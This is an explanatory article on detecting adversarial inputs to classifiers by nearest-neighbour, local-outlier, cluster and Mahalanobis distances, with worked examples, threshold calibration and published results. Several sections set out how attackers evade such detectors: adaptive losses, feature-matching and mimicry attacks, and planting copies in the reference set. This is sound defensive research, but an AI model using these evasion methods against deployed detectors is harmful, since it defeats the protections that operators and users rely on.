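# Detecting adversarial inputs by distance: nearest-neighbour outlier scores and the attacks that stay within the normal data

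## Adversarial inputs, outliers and what "in-distribution" means

Distance-based detection defends machine-learning models against tampered inputs. The defender measures how far each new input lies from a stored set of ordinary examples, called the reference set, and flags the input if the distance is too large. The defender can measure the distance to the nearest stored examples, to the centre of a cluster of them, or to the mean of a Gaussian fitted to the data. Researchers have tried the idea on image classifiers, on language models, and on training data that an attacker may have contaminated. It often works against attackers who ignore it, but often fails when they keep their input, or the model's internal representation of it, close to ordinary data.

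### Classifiers and feature vectors

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, which are just a long list of numbers, and returns a label such as "truck" or "airplane". Most are neural networks, meaning chains of functions called layers, each of which turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the whole network as

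$$f(x) = F_n(F_{n-1}(\dots F_2(F_1(x))))$$

where $x$ is the image and $F_i$ is the $i$-th layer. The last layer gives one number per class, and the label is the class with the largest number.

An input's feature vector is the list of numbers that a chosen layer of the network produces for it. When the network is an encoder, which is designed to produce such a list, the output is called an embedding. In a well-trained network, two photographs of trucks usually have similar feature vectors at the later layers, even if hardly any of their pixels match. Two pictures with similar pixels can also show different things, so many distance detectors measure distances between feature vectors instead of pixels.

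### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has chosen or altered so that the model gives an output the attacker wants. The standard demonstration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda and worked out, for each pixel value, whether raising it or lowering it would increase the network's error. Then they moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

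$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss that training tries to minimize, $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. With $\epsilon = .007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, the picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that time, labelled it a gibbon.

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change to the original that the attacker allows. It has to be stated with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an $L_\infty$ budget of .007 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to .007. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it lets the attacker change some values much more than others. GoogLeNet's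 input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Shifting all of them by .007 makes a change with an $L_2$ norm of about 2.7. The same $L_2$ budget would also allow the attacker to move seven of the numbers by a whole unit each, which leaves a few visible specks on an otherwise unchanged image.

Some attackers want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), while others accept any wrong label. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies both as evasion, meaning attacks on a model already in use, and uses "poisoning" for attacks that tamper with training. A distance detector is also vulnerable to a form of poisoning, because an attacker who can add examples to the reference set can change what counts as normal.

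### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score $s(x)$, which should be high for suspicious inputs, and flags $x$ when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. For a distance detector, the score is some distance from $x$ to the reference set, such as the k-NN distance, which is the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored example.

To set the threshold, the defender usually scores a fresh batch of ordinary inputs and picks the value that a fixed share of them exceeds. If that share is 5%, the false-positive rate (the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags) is 5%. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either is of little use without the other. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tried two detectors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in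 ten classes, and found that a detection rate of 70% came with a false-positive rate of 40%, which is too high for practical use. Even a 1% false-positive rate would cause 10,000 false alarms a day in a service that receives a million ordinary images daily.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random ordinary one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would choose, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a false-positive rate of 1%.

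Some of the original papers reverse the meaning of "false positive". Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, call an input "positive" when the detector accepts it as natural, so their false-positive rate is the share of attacks that get through. Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which mostly looks for inputs from classes that the model never trained on, uses a similar convention. Its usual metric, FPR95, is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when the threshold keeps 95% of ordinary inputs. If outliers are counted as positives instead, an FPR95 of 30% is a detection rate of 70% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

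An attack on a deployed system works only if it changes the model's answer and also passes the detector. Malinin and Gales observe that an ordinary ROC curve does not count an attack's failure to change the answer as a success for the defender, and they propose a "joint success rate" that counts only attacks that do both.

### Oblivious and adaptive attackers

The same detector can appear to work very well or not at all, depending on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and find inputs that fool it. Those inputs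 often fool the real detector too.

The zero-knowledge attacker is oblivious, meaning unaware of the detector, and the other two attackers are adaptive. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a zero-knowledge attacker who has the classifier's parameters and lacks only knowledge of the detector. So when a paper reports results against "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model, it is worth checking whether the attacker also had access to the detector.

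The method of Carlini and Wagner makes the difference concrete. Their basic attack looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second, $\ell$, decreases as the score for the attacker's chosen label rises relative to the other labels, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. To make an oblivious attack adaptive, the attacker replaces $\ell$ with a loss that is low only when the image both fools the classifier and passes the detector. Everything else can stay the same. Finding a good loss takes some care, and they warn that the most obvious one often makes a detector look much more robust than it is.

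One of their targets was a defence from *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017), which retrained a classifier with an extra output class for adversarial inputs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of Carlini and Wagner's oblivious attacks. The adaptive version of the same attack succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. This defence does not measure distance, but defences that do also need testing against adaptive attacks. NIST now advises anyone proposing a mitigation to test it against strong adaptive attacks.

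### The off-manifold hypothesis

The usual reason for expecting an imperceptibly altered picture to be an outlier involves the data manifold, the thin, lower-dimensional region near which ordinary data are supposed to lie. A manifold is, loosely, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. An example is a curled sheet of paper in a room, which has two dimensions even though locating a point on it in the room takes three coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of its 32 × 32 pixels. Nearly every point in that space is static. Recognisable photographs fill a tiny part of it, and the ways of moving from one photograph to a similar one, such as turning a truck a little or dimming the light, are few compared with 3,072.

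The off-manifold hypothesis is that adversarial inputs lie close to the manifold of normal data but not on it. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) traces it to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work on naturally occurring data but fail at points of low probability. The intuition in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) is that moving along the manifold changes what a picture shows, and an adversarial change does not, so the adversarial change must push the picture off the manifold. The paper adopts this conclusion as a working assumption and builds a detector on it.

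The argument has a gap, because a small step along the manifold might leave the subject of the picture unchanged and still cross into a region where the classifier is wrong. Malinin and Gales, who otherwise favour the hypothesis, concede that any classifier that makes mistakes on natural images has natural images near its decision boundaries that an attacker could use.

Grosse and colleagues argue from statistics instead. They reason that if adversarial inputs had the same distribution as the training data, the classifier would get them right. Since it gets them wrong, the distributions must differ, and a statistical test should detect the difference. In their experiments it did, typically with batches of about 50 adversarial inputs. But a test on batches is much weaker than a test on one input, because two distributions can differ without a single sample revealing which one it came from,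 just as one toss can't reveal whether a coin is biased. They acknowledge this limit, which they tried to get around by adding the extra output class, and note in a footnote that later optimisation-based attacks beat their approach.

The term "in-distribution" is also hard to apply to a single image. A distribution describes a process that generates many inputs, so "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to an individual image, as *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) points out. Asking whether the image still lies on the data manifold is a better-posed question, but no one can answer it exactly for real photographs, because no one can write down their manifold. Even the existence of that manifold is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Researchers who want certainty use synthetic data that they generated themselves. The same paper does this with Squiggles, a family of datasets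 where the manifold is known and the true label of any point on it can be computed. For natural images, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) listed the idea that adversarial examples lie off the manifold as one of several competing hypotheses, and found no evidence that settled it. Some later experiments have supported the idea and others have contradicted it.

### Two ways to look ordinary

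A detector has access only to a distance score, not to the manifold, so it is useful to define an in-distribution attack as one whose score is no higher than that of ordinary inputs. An attack can meet this definition in two quite different ways.

In an on-manifold attack, the input lies on or near the data manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) gives the cleanest example, using artificial data. The data are points on two concentric spheres, and the classifier has to say which sphere a point belongs to. The attack starts from a correctly classified point and takes small steps that increase the classifier's error. After each step it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, which puts it back on the same sphere, and it stops at the first misclassification. The misclassified point therefore still belongs to its original class and lies where ordinary data occur.

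In a feature-matching attack, the input's feature vector lies among ordinary ones, whether or not the input itself does. Suppose that ordinary pictures have 100 pixels and are either blank, with every pixel 0, or contain a stroke, with five pixels equal to 1 and the rest 0. The network's feature layer computes only the sum of the pixels, which is 0 for blank pictures and 5 for stroke pictures. An attacker takes a blank picture and adds 0.05 to every pixel. No ordinary picture is faint grey all over, so the input is off the manifold, but its feature is exactly 5. A detector that measures distance between features therefore finds zero distance to the stroke pictures. The classifier labels the picture "stroke" because its remaining layers depend only on that feature. The same principle applies to real feature vectors, which have hundreds or thousands of entries, though matching them takes an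 optimisation like the one above.

### Mimicry in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem well before it arose in image classification. In the 1990s and 2000s they built intrusion detectors that learned what normal activity looked like and raised an alarm at deviations. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied detectors that monitor a program's requests to its operating system and count short sequences absent from a database of normal behaviour. They showed that an intruder could often arrange harmful actions into a pattern that the detector would accept as normal, and named this a mimicry attack. They also assumed that attackers would adapt to the detector, arguing that the source code of any popular detector will leak and that an attacker can approximate its database by observing the same software on other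 machines.

Four years later Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, did something similar to a detector of network traffic, disguising attack traffic so that its byte frequencies matched the normal profile. The detector's score is a form of distance. For each possible byte value, it compares the frequency in a packet with the average in normal traffic, divides the difference by the usual spread of that byte's frequency, and adds up the results. Because the detector ran at network speed, it could use only simple statistics of this kind, and the attacker had to imitate only those. Fogla and colleagues note that, in theory, an attacker need only match a single normal packet perfectly, provided that the detector does not already flag that packet by mistake.

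## How neighbour and cluster distances become outlier scores

The traffic detector that Fogla and colleagues evaded was built in the same five steps as nearly all distance detectors. Its designers chose a space (byte frequencies), stored a description of ordinary data in it, chose a distance measure, reduced the distances to one number and set a threshold. Each choice can change which inputs the detector flags.

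Outlier scores for neural networks usually use distances in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. In many image classifiers, each number in that layer is the average response of one learned pattern detector, called a channel, over all positions in the picture. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, argue that averaging discards useful evidence, such as each channel's strongest response. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, joins the 512 numbers of a late layer to 128 from an earlier one, on the grounds that early layers respond to texture and late ones to content.

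### The formulas

Let $x$ be the point to score and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the reference set, all in the chosen space. Write $r_k(x)$ for the straight-line distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest reference point. The simplest score is that distance itself:

$$s(x) = r_k(x)$$

In 2000 Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, ranked all the points of a data set this way and declared those at the top of the ranking to be outliers. A close relative averages the distances to all $k$ nearest points. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, treat the two as members of one family:

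$$s_q(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x)^q\right)^{1/q}$$

With $q = 1$ this is the average, and as $q$ grows it approaches the $k$-th distance alone.

Both versions allow the ordinary data to have any shape, such as a ring, a curved sheet or several separate clumps, but they assume that a given distance means the same thing everywhere. If some ordinary data are dense and some sparse, a single threshold will be too loose for the dense data or too strict for the sparse data.

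The local outlier factor (LOF), which Markus Breunig and three colleagues introduced in 2000, is meant to fix this. It compares the density around $x$ with the density around the neighbours of $x$. The first step is a smoothed distance from $x$ to a neighbour $o$, which can't fall below the neighbour's own $k$-th neighbour distance:

$$\mathrm{reach}_k(x, o) = \max\{r_k(o),\ \|x - o\|\}$$

The local density of $x$ is one divided by the average smoothed distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, a set written $N_k(x)$:

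$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \mathrm{reach}_k(x, o)\right)^{-1}$$

The score is then the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of $x$:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(x)}$$

A value near 1 means that the data are about as dense around $x$ as around its neighbours, and a value of 2 means that they are twice as dense around the neighbours. Density can vary across the dataset, as long as it changes little within a neighbourhood.

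The remaining scores replace the stored points with a summary of them. K-means clustering chooses a fixed number of centres $c_1, \dots, c_J$ so that the squared distances from the reference points to their nearest centres add up to as little as possible. The score is the distance to the nearest centre:

$$s(x) = \min_j \|x - c_j\|$$

Scoring a point by its distance to the nearest cluster centre suits round clusters of similar width. It can fail completely on other shapes. For example, if the ordinary data form a ring and there is one centre, the centre sits in the empty middle, and a point there scores zero.

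Mahalanobis distance allows for clusters that are stretched. In the usual version for classifiers, the defender computes a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them together, which records how much the features vary around their class means in each direction. The score is

$$s(x) = \min_c\ (x - \mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x - \mu_c)$$

This is a squared distance. The inverse matrix gives less weight to differences in directions where ordinary data vary a lot. Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++* that the formula assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance.

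### A worked example

Eight reference points lie in the plane in two groups of four. The tight group is at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the corners of a unit square. The loose group is at (20, 0), (26, 0), (20, 6) and (26, 6), the corners of a square with sides of length 6. New input A is at (3, 0), just outside the tight group, and new input B is at (23, 0), midway along one side of the loose square. Most people looking at a plot would call A the outlier.

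With $k = 2$, A's nearest neighbours are (1, 0) at distance 2 and (1, 1) at distance $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so its k-NN distance is 2.24. B is 3 away from both of its nearest neighbours, so its k-NN distance is 3, which makes it the more unusual point by this score.

For the local outlier factor, every tight point has its second neighbour at distance 1 and every loose point has it at distance 6, so the densities are 1 in the tight group and 1/6 in the loose one. A's smoothed distances are 2 and 2.24, which average 2.12, so its density is 1/2.12 and its factor is 2.12. B's true distances of 3 are below the floor of 6, so its density is 1/6, the same as its neighbours', and its factor is exactly 1.

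K-means with two clusters places the centres at (0.5, 0.5) and (23, 3). A is 2.55 from the first and B is 3 from the second. For Mahalanobis distance, the shared variance of each coordinate is 4.625, the average of its variance in the tight group (0.25) and in the loose one (9).

| Score | Input A | Input B | More unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd-neighbour distance | 2.24 | 3.00 | B |
| Mean distance to 2 neighbours | 2.12 | 3.00 | B |
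| Local outlier factor, k = 2 | 2.12 | 1.00 | A |
| Nearest k-means centre | 2.55 | 3.00 | B |
| Mahalanobis (squared), shared covariance | 1.41 | 1.95 | B |
| Mahalanobis (squared), separate covariances | 26.0 | 1.0 | A |

The last two rows use the same means and differ only in whether the groups share a covariance matrix. Sharing it makes the tight group appear spread out enough that A falls well inside it.

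The k-NN threshold also has to accept the loose group. Each loose point has a k-NN distance of 6 when the defender removes it and scores it against the rest. A threshold that accepts those points also accepts an adversarial input almost six units from the tight group, whose sides are only one unit long.

Gu and colleagues confirm in simulations that the local outlier factor catches local anomalies like A that plain neighbour distances miss, but they also find that it often misses anomalies that form a cluster of their own, because each one is as crowded as its neighbours. On *musk*, one of their 23 real data sets, it had an AUROC of 0.29, worse than guessing, while the mean distance to the neighbours reached 0.94 and the distance to the $k$-th neighbour 1.00. However, they were looking for anomalies within the data set itself, and a defender's reference set, if clean, contains no such clusters.

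### Nearest neighbours in a network's features

Neighbour distances were a standard tool for tables of data long before they caught on for neural networks. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, made the case for them there. Their procedure has few steps. They run every training image through the finished classifier and take the penultimate feature vector $\phi(x)$. They then scale it to unit length:

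$$z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

A new image goes through the same two steps, and its score is the distance from its $z$ to the $k$-th nearest stored $z$. The threshold is set so that 95% of ordinary inputs score below it and are kept. The procedure needs no examples of outliers.

The scaling looks like a detail, but it matters more than anything else in the method. Sun and colleagues report that it cut the share of outliers accepted at that threshold (FPR95) by 61 percentage points. Ordinary images tended to have longer feature vectors than outliers, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. After scaling, only direction counts. For two unit vectors $u$ and $v$,

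$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u \cdot v$$

so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by the angle between the vectors.

Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They trained the network with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, and set $k = 1000$. The outliers came from four other collections of photographs. The neighbour detector accepted 38.5% of them on average, ranging from 15.6% of texture photographs to 59.2% of photographs of places. A Mahalanobis detector on the same network accepted 63.2% on average. When they trained the network with an ordinary classification loss instead, the neighbour detector accepted 54.7% and the Mahalanobis detector 87.4%.

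They also compared the local outlier factor with the $k$-th distance on CIFAR-10, using the same features for both. The local outlier factor accepted 40.1% of outliers, while the $k$-th distance accepted 11.1%. Perhaps contrastive training had already made the classes about equally compact, so there was little need to correct for local density.

### Neighbours and Gaussians since 2025

Sun and colleagues attributed the weakness of Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet to the Gaussian assumption, which becomes less plausible with 1,000 classes. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models and found that much of the weakness came from variation in the lengths of the feature vectors, which is easier to repair. If features were Gaussian in a high-dimensional space, their lengths would hardly vary, because the squared length would stay close to $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|^2$ (the total variance plus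 the squared length of the mean). In many models the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes.

As a result, in one of the models they examined closely, inputs with short feature vectors got low Mahalanobis scores whether they were ordinary or not. Plain black or single-colour pictures produce little activity in the network, so they tend to have short vectors. On three different models, the Mahalanobis detector failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 simple tests with synthetic images of this sort. With the feature vectors scaled to unit length, it failed none.

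Scaling helped with the photographs too. Averaged over the 44 models and five outlier collections, the detectors accepted these shares of outliers:

| Score | FPR95, average over 44 models |
|---|---|
| k-NN distance, unit-length features | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis, raw features | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis, unit-length features | 34.9% |

So even the raw Mahalanobis score beat k-NN on average, the reverse of the 2022 finding. The choice of model explains at least part of this. On a contrastively trained ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested, raw Mahalanobis distance accepted 95.5% of outliers and k-NN 47.0%, but scaling lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 44.5%. On another ResNet-50, more accurate than the one Sun and colleagues trained with an ordinary loss (80.9% against 75.1%), the raw Mahalanobis score accepted only 49.5% of outliers, against 67.8% for k-NN. The two studies also used different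 outlier collections, so the comparison isn't exact, but a general ranking of the two scores is hard to believe when their order can reverse between two networks of the same design.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) reach a similar conclusion from smaller data sets in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Which scores did best depended on how different the outliers were and on how the network arranged its features. Scores that rely on class centres and decision boundaries did better when each class's features had contracted towards a single point, a tendency known as neural collapse. They then trained a predictor that takes eight measurements of this contraction and returns a shortlist of suitable scores. When they applied it to a different network design from the one it was trained on, the shortfall from the best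 available score was 55–80% smaller than if they had always used the strongest single score. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because they judged the shortlist by its best member, and a defender without outliers to test on wouldn't know which member that was.

Ray, by contrast, found that contraction hurt detection. Adding a training term that pulls features towards their class centres lowered his Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.948 to 0.937, although it improved classification. He also reports that the detector beat k-NN by 0.948 to 0.897. This is weak evidence that its distance is better, because he trained the detector's last stage on photographs of house numbers from a collection that also supplied part of the test data, while the k-NN score used no outliers for training.

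All of these tests used ordinary photographs from elsewhere, or noise, rather than images that someone had altered to deceive a classifier.

### The choice of k and the purity of the reference set

A small $k$ makes the score depend on a few stored points, which might be mislabelled or unusual. A large $k$ makes the score depend less on each point, but it also brings in neighbours from outside small clusters. Suppose the defender in the worked example uses $k = 5$. The tight group has only four points, so the fifth neighbour of anything near it lies in the loose group. The ranking is then reversed, with a new input at (1, 0), the same position as a stored point, scoring 19 and input A scoring only 17 because it is slightly nearer the loose group.

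On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000 and did best with 1,000, which is about the number of training images per class. When they kept a random 1% of the images, the best $k$ fell to 10. The fraction $k/n$ seems to matter more than $k$ itself. Averaging the distances to the $k$ neighbours worked about as well as using the $k$-th distance, but the two can differ on other data. On *optdigits*, one of the sets Gu and colleagues used, the average had an AUROC of 0.54 and the $k$-th distance 0.84. This is probably because the anomalies in *optdigits* sit close together, so their first few neighbours are other anomalies, which lowers their average distance.

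The same mechanism makes a contaminated reference set dangerous. If an attacker plants at least $k$ copies of a planned input in the set, the input's k-NN distance is zero and the detector cannot flag it. With a smaller number of copies, $j$, the $k$-th neighbour is now the $(k-j)$-th ordinary one, so the score falls, often only slightly. Gu and colleagues give the general condition that $k/n$ must exceed the contaminated share of the data. With 50,000 reference points and $k = 50$, the number of planted copies must therefore stay below 50, or 0.1% of the set. Centres and covariances have a different weakness, because every planted point shifts them, and a distant one shifts them a lot.

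Contamination can also enter through the labels. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, deliberately mislabelled 10%, 30% or 50% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The images in the reference set were all genuine, but training on the wrong labels blurred the network's clusters, and k-NN detection got worse.

### Search cost

Scoring a new input by Mahalanobis distance requires only the class means and one matrix, while k-NN distance requires the whole reference set. For ImageNet, that set is about 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or roughly 10 gigabytes at standard precision, and a plain search computes the distance from each new input to every vector.

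The extra search time was manageable in practice. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for fast neighbour search, and measured 10.5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 7.0 for running the network without a search. Their Mahalanobis detector took 28.3 milliseconds. When they searched only 1% of the reference set, the extra time was too small to measure, and the share of outliers accepted rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

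Scoring a whole data set against itself is harder, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. This was the main problem for Ramaswamy and colleagues. Their fastest algorithm divides the data into blocks and discards a block as soon as it is clear that no point in it could be among the top outliers.

### High dimension

A more basic worry is that in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour may be hardly closer than its farthest. In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999), Kevin Beyer and colleagues proved that if the spread of distances shrinks relative to their average as dimensions are added, the nearest and farthest points end up at almost the same distance. They saw the effect in as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

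A short calculation shows where it comes from. Take two points whose $d$ coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The squared difference in one coordinate has mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. Adding up $d$ of them gives a squared distance with mean $d/6$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{7d/180}$, so the relative spread is

$$\frac{\sqrt{7d/180}}{d/6} \approx \frac{1.18}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points is 84% of the mean in two dimensions, so some points are much nearer than others. In 512 dimensions it is about 5% of the mean. A point's nearest neighbour is then barely nearer than a random point, and small random differences determine which point is nearest.

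The calculation assumes that the coordinates are independent, but the features of a trained network are far from independent. Unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which puts unit vectors about 1.41 apart. Images of the same class point in similar directions, so the distances between them can be much smaller. Beyer and colleagues noted that their result may not apply to clustered data if the query falls in one of the clusters. How similar distances become depends roughly on the number of directions in which the data really vary, and contrastive training keeps that number low.

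High dimensionality hurts some outlier scores more than others. Gu and colleagues tested methods on six data sets with 30 to 4,970 dimensions. On three of the four data sets with the most dimensions, the local outlier factor did best of the established methods, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.78, compared with 0.57 to 0.72 for the mean neighbour distance. No method did much better than chance on the fourth. On the remaining two, with 30 and 33 dimensions, the mean neighbour distance did best, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both.

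### What the theory guarantees

Gu and colleagues also supply guarantees for the whole family of neighbour scores. In their model a share $\gamma$ of the data comes from an anomalous distribution and the rest from a normal one, and the regions that the two occupy don't overlap. The score computed from $n$ points estimates an ideal score, the one an infinite sample would give. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error at every point of the space is at most

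$$C\,\beta\left(\beta + \sqrt{k/n}\right), \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\tfrac{4}{n}\left((d+1)\ln 2n + \ln \tfrac{8}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $C$ depends on the distribution. If $k/n$ exceeds $\gamma$ and the normal data are dense enough away from their edges, then every normal point deep inside the normal region scores lower than every anomaly. Mistakes happen only near the boundary, and if the gap between the two regions is wide enough there are none.

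This is a useful description of where neighbour scores go wrong, but the bound is loose at realistic sizes. In the CIFAR-10 setting of Sun and colleagues, with 50,000 reference points, 512 dimensions and $k = 50$, the value of $\beta$ for 95% confidence is about 0.69. The share of the distribution inside the ball that reaches the $k$-th neighbour should be 0.1%, but the bound allows an error of about 50 percentage points. A second version of the bound covers only the reference points and doesn't depend on the dimension, but it still allows an error of about 0.4 percentage points, several times the share itself.

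The assumption of separate regions matters more for security, because an in-distribution attack is an attempt to violate it by removing the distance between anomalies and normal data. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding the $k$-th distance is equivalent to the best possible decision under an estimated density, provided that outliers are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense region. An attacker who deliberately chooses where to place an outlier doesn't satisfy that condition either.

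### Setting the threshold

The last step is to set a threshold, which the defender can do in a way that guarantees the average false-alarm rate. Suppose the defender sets aside 999 ordinary inputs that they did not use to train the network or build the reference set, scores them, and takes the 950th smallest score as the threshold. If a new ordinary input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores. It causes a false alarm if it is one of the 50 highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any score and any number of dimensions. The 5% is an average over possible sets of 999 inputs, and the true rate for one particular set will usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

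The argument fails if the defender calibrates on the data used to fit the detector. In the extreme case, $k = 1$ and each reference point is scored against a set that still contains it, so every point is its own nearest neighbour and every score is zero. A threshold of zero then flags every new input that isn't an exact copy of a stored one. Leaving each point out while scoring it removes this error, but another remains if the network was trained on the same points. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that neural collapse often appears in training data and not in test data. Training images then lie closer to each other than new images will lie to them, so the threshold is too low and the real false-positive rate is higher than the stated one.

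Mahalanobis distance has the same problem even when the network never saw the data. Consider 1,000 reference points from a single Gaussian class in 512 dimensions. The average squared distance of these points from their own mean, measured with their own covariance, is exactly 512, whatever the data look like. The expected value for a new point from the same class is

$$\frac{(n+1)\,d}{n-d-2} = \frac{1001 \times 512}{486} \approx 1055$$

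The fitted matrix fits random quirks of the sample that a new point doesn't share. A threshold that keeps 95% of the reference points would be near 550 and would flag almost every new input, so the false-positive rate would be close to 100% instead of the nominal 5%. With 50,000 reference points, the average scores of new and reference points differ by only about 1%, so the error can go unnoticed on large benchmarks and then appear in a small deployment.

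Al Azad and Ibrahim choose their threshold on a validation set, while *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes taking it from the sorted $k$-th neighbour distances of the reference set itself. The second method can come close to the stated error rate, but only if each point is left out of its own neighbour search and the encoder was trained on other data.

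Even a well-calibrated threshold sets only the overall false-alarm rate. In the worked example, any false alarms would fall mostly on the loose group. Müller and Hein tested one of their detectors on ordinary ImageNet test images, with a threshold that accepted 95% of them. The rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes with raw features, and from 728 with unit-length features. The detector rejected no images from the remaining classes, which suggests that the threshold is looser for those classes than the overall 5% rejection rate implies.

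## Why a small change to an input can move it away from the data

A limited change to an input can change its distance score only by a limited amount. In pixel space, this limit is so low that small attacks barely affect the score. The same small change can move a feature vector much further, which makes small attacks easier to detect but also gives the attacker a way to lower the score.

### Distance in pixel space

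Suppose an attacker moves an input from $x$ to $x'$, a straight-line distance of $\delta$. The $k$ nearest reference points of $x$ all lie within $r_k(x)$ of it. A detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality), so each of those points is at most $r_k(x) + \delta$ from $x'$. At least $k$ reference points therefore lie within that distance of $x'$. The same argument works with $x$ and $x'$ swapped, which gives

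$$|r_k(x') - r_k(x)| \le \delta$$

The bound also holds for the average distance to the $k$ nearest points and for the distance to the nearest k-means centre. It doesn't hold for the local outlier factor, which can jump when one neighbour replaces another.

Attacks on CIFAR-10 often use an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 when colour values run from 0 to 1. If all 3,072 values change by the full amount, the $L_2$ length of the change is

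$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

so the k-NN distance in pixel space can rise by at most 1.74. If an ordinary image scores more than 1.74 below the threshold, no attack on it within this budget can trigger the alarm.

The actual rise is usually much smaller, because a step has to point directly away from the neighbours to reach the limit. Most directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the line joining an image to any given neighbour. If the neighbour is 10 units away, a perpendicular step of 1.74 increases the distance to $\sqrt{10^2 + 1.74^2} \approx 10.15$. The score rises by 1.5%, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between ordinary images.

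Nor does the attack bring the image close to pictures of another class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the $L_\infty$ distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. These are the smallest distances they found, next to the budgets that attackers typically use:

| Data | Test image to another class | Training image to another class | Typical budget |
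|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
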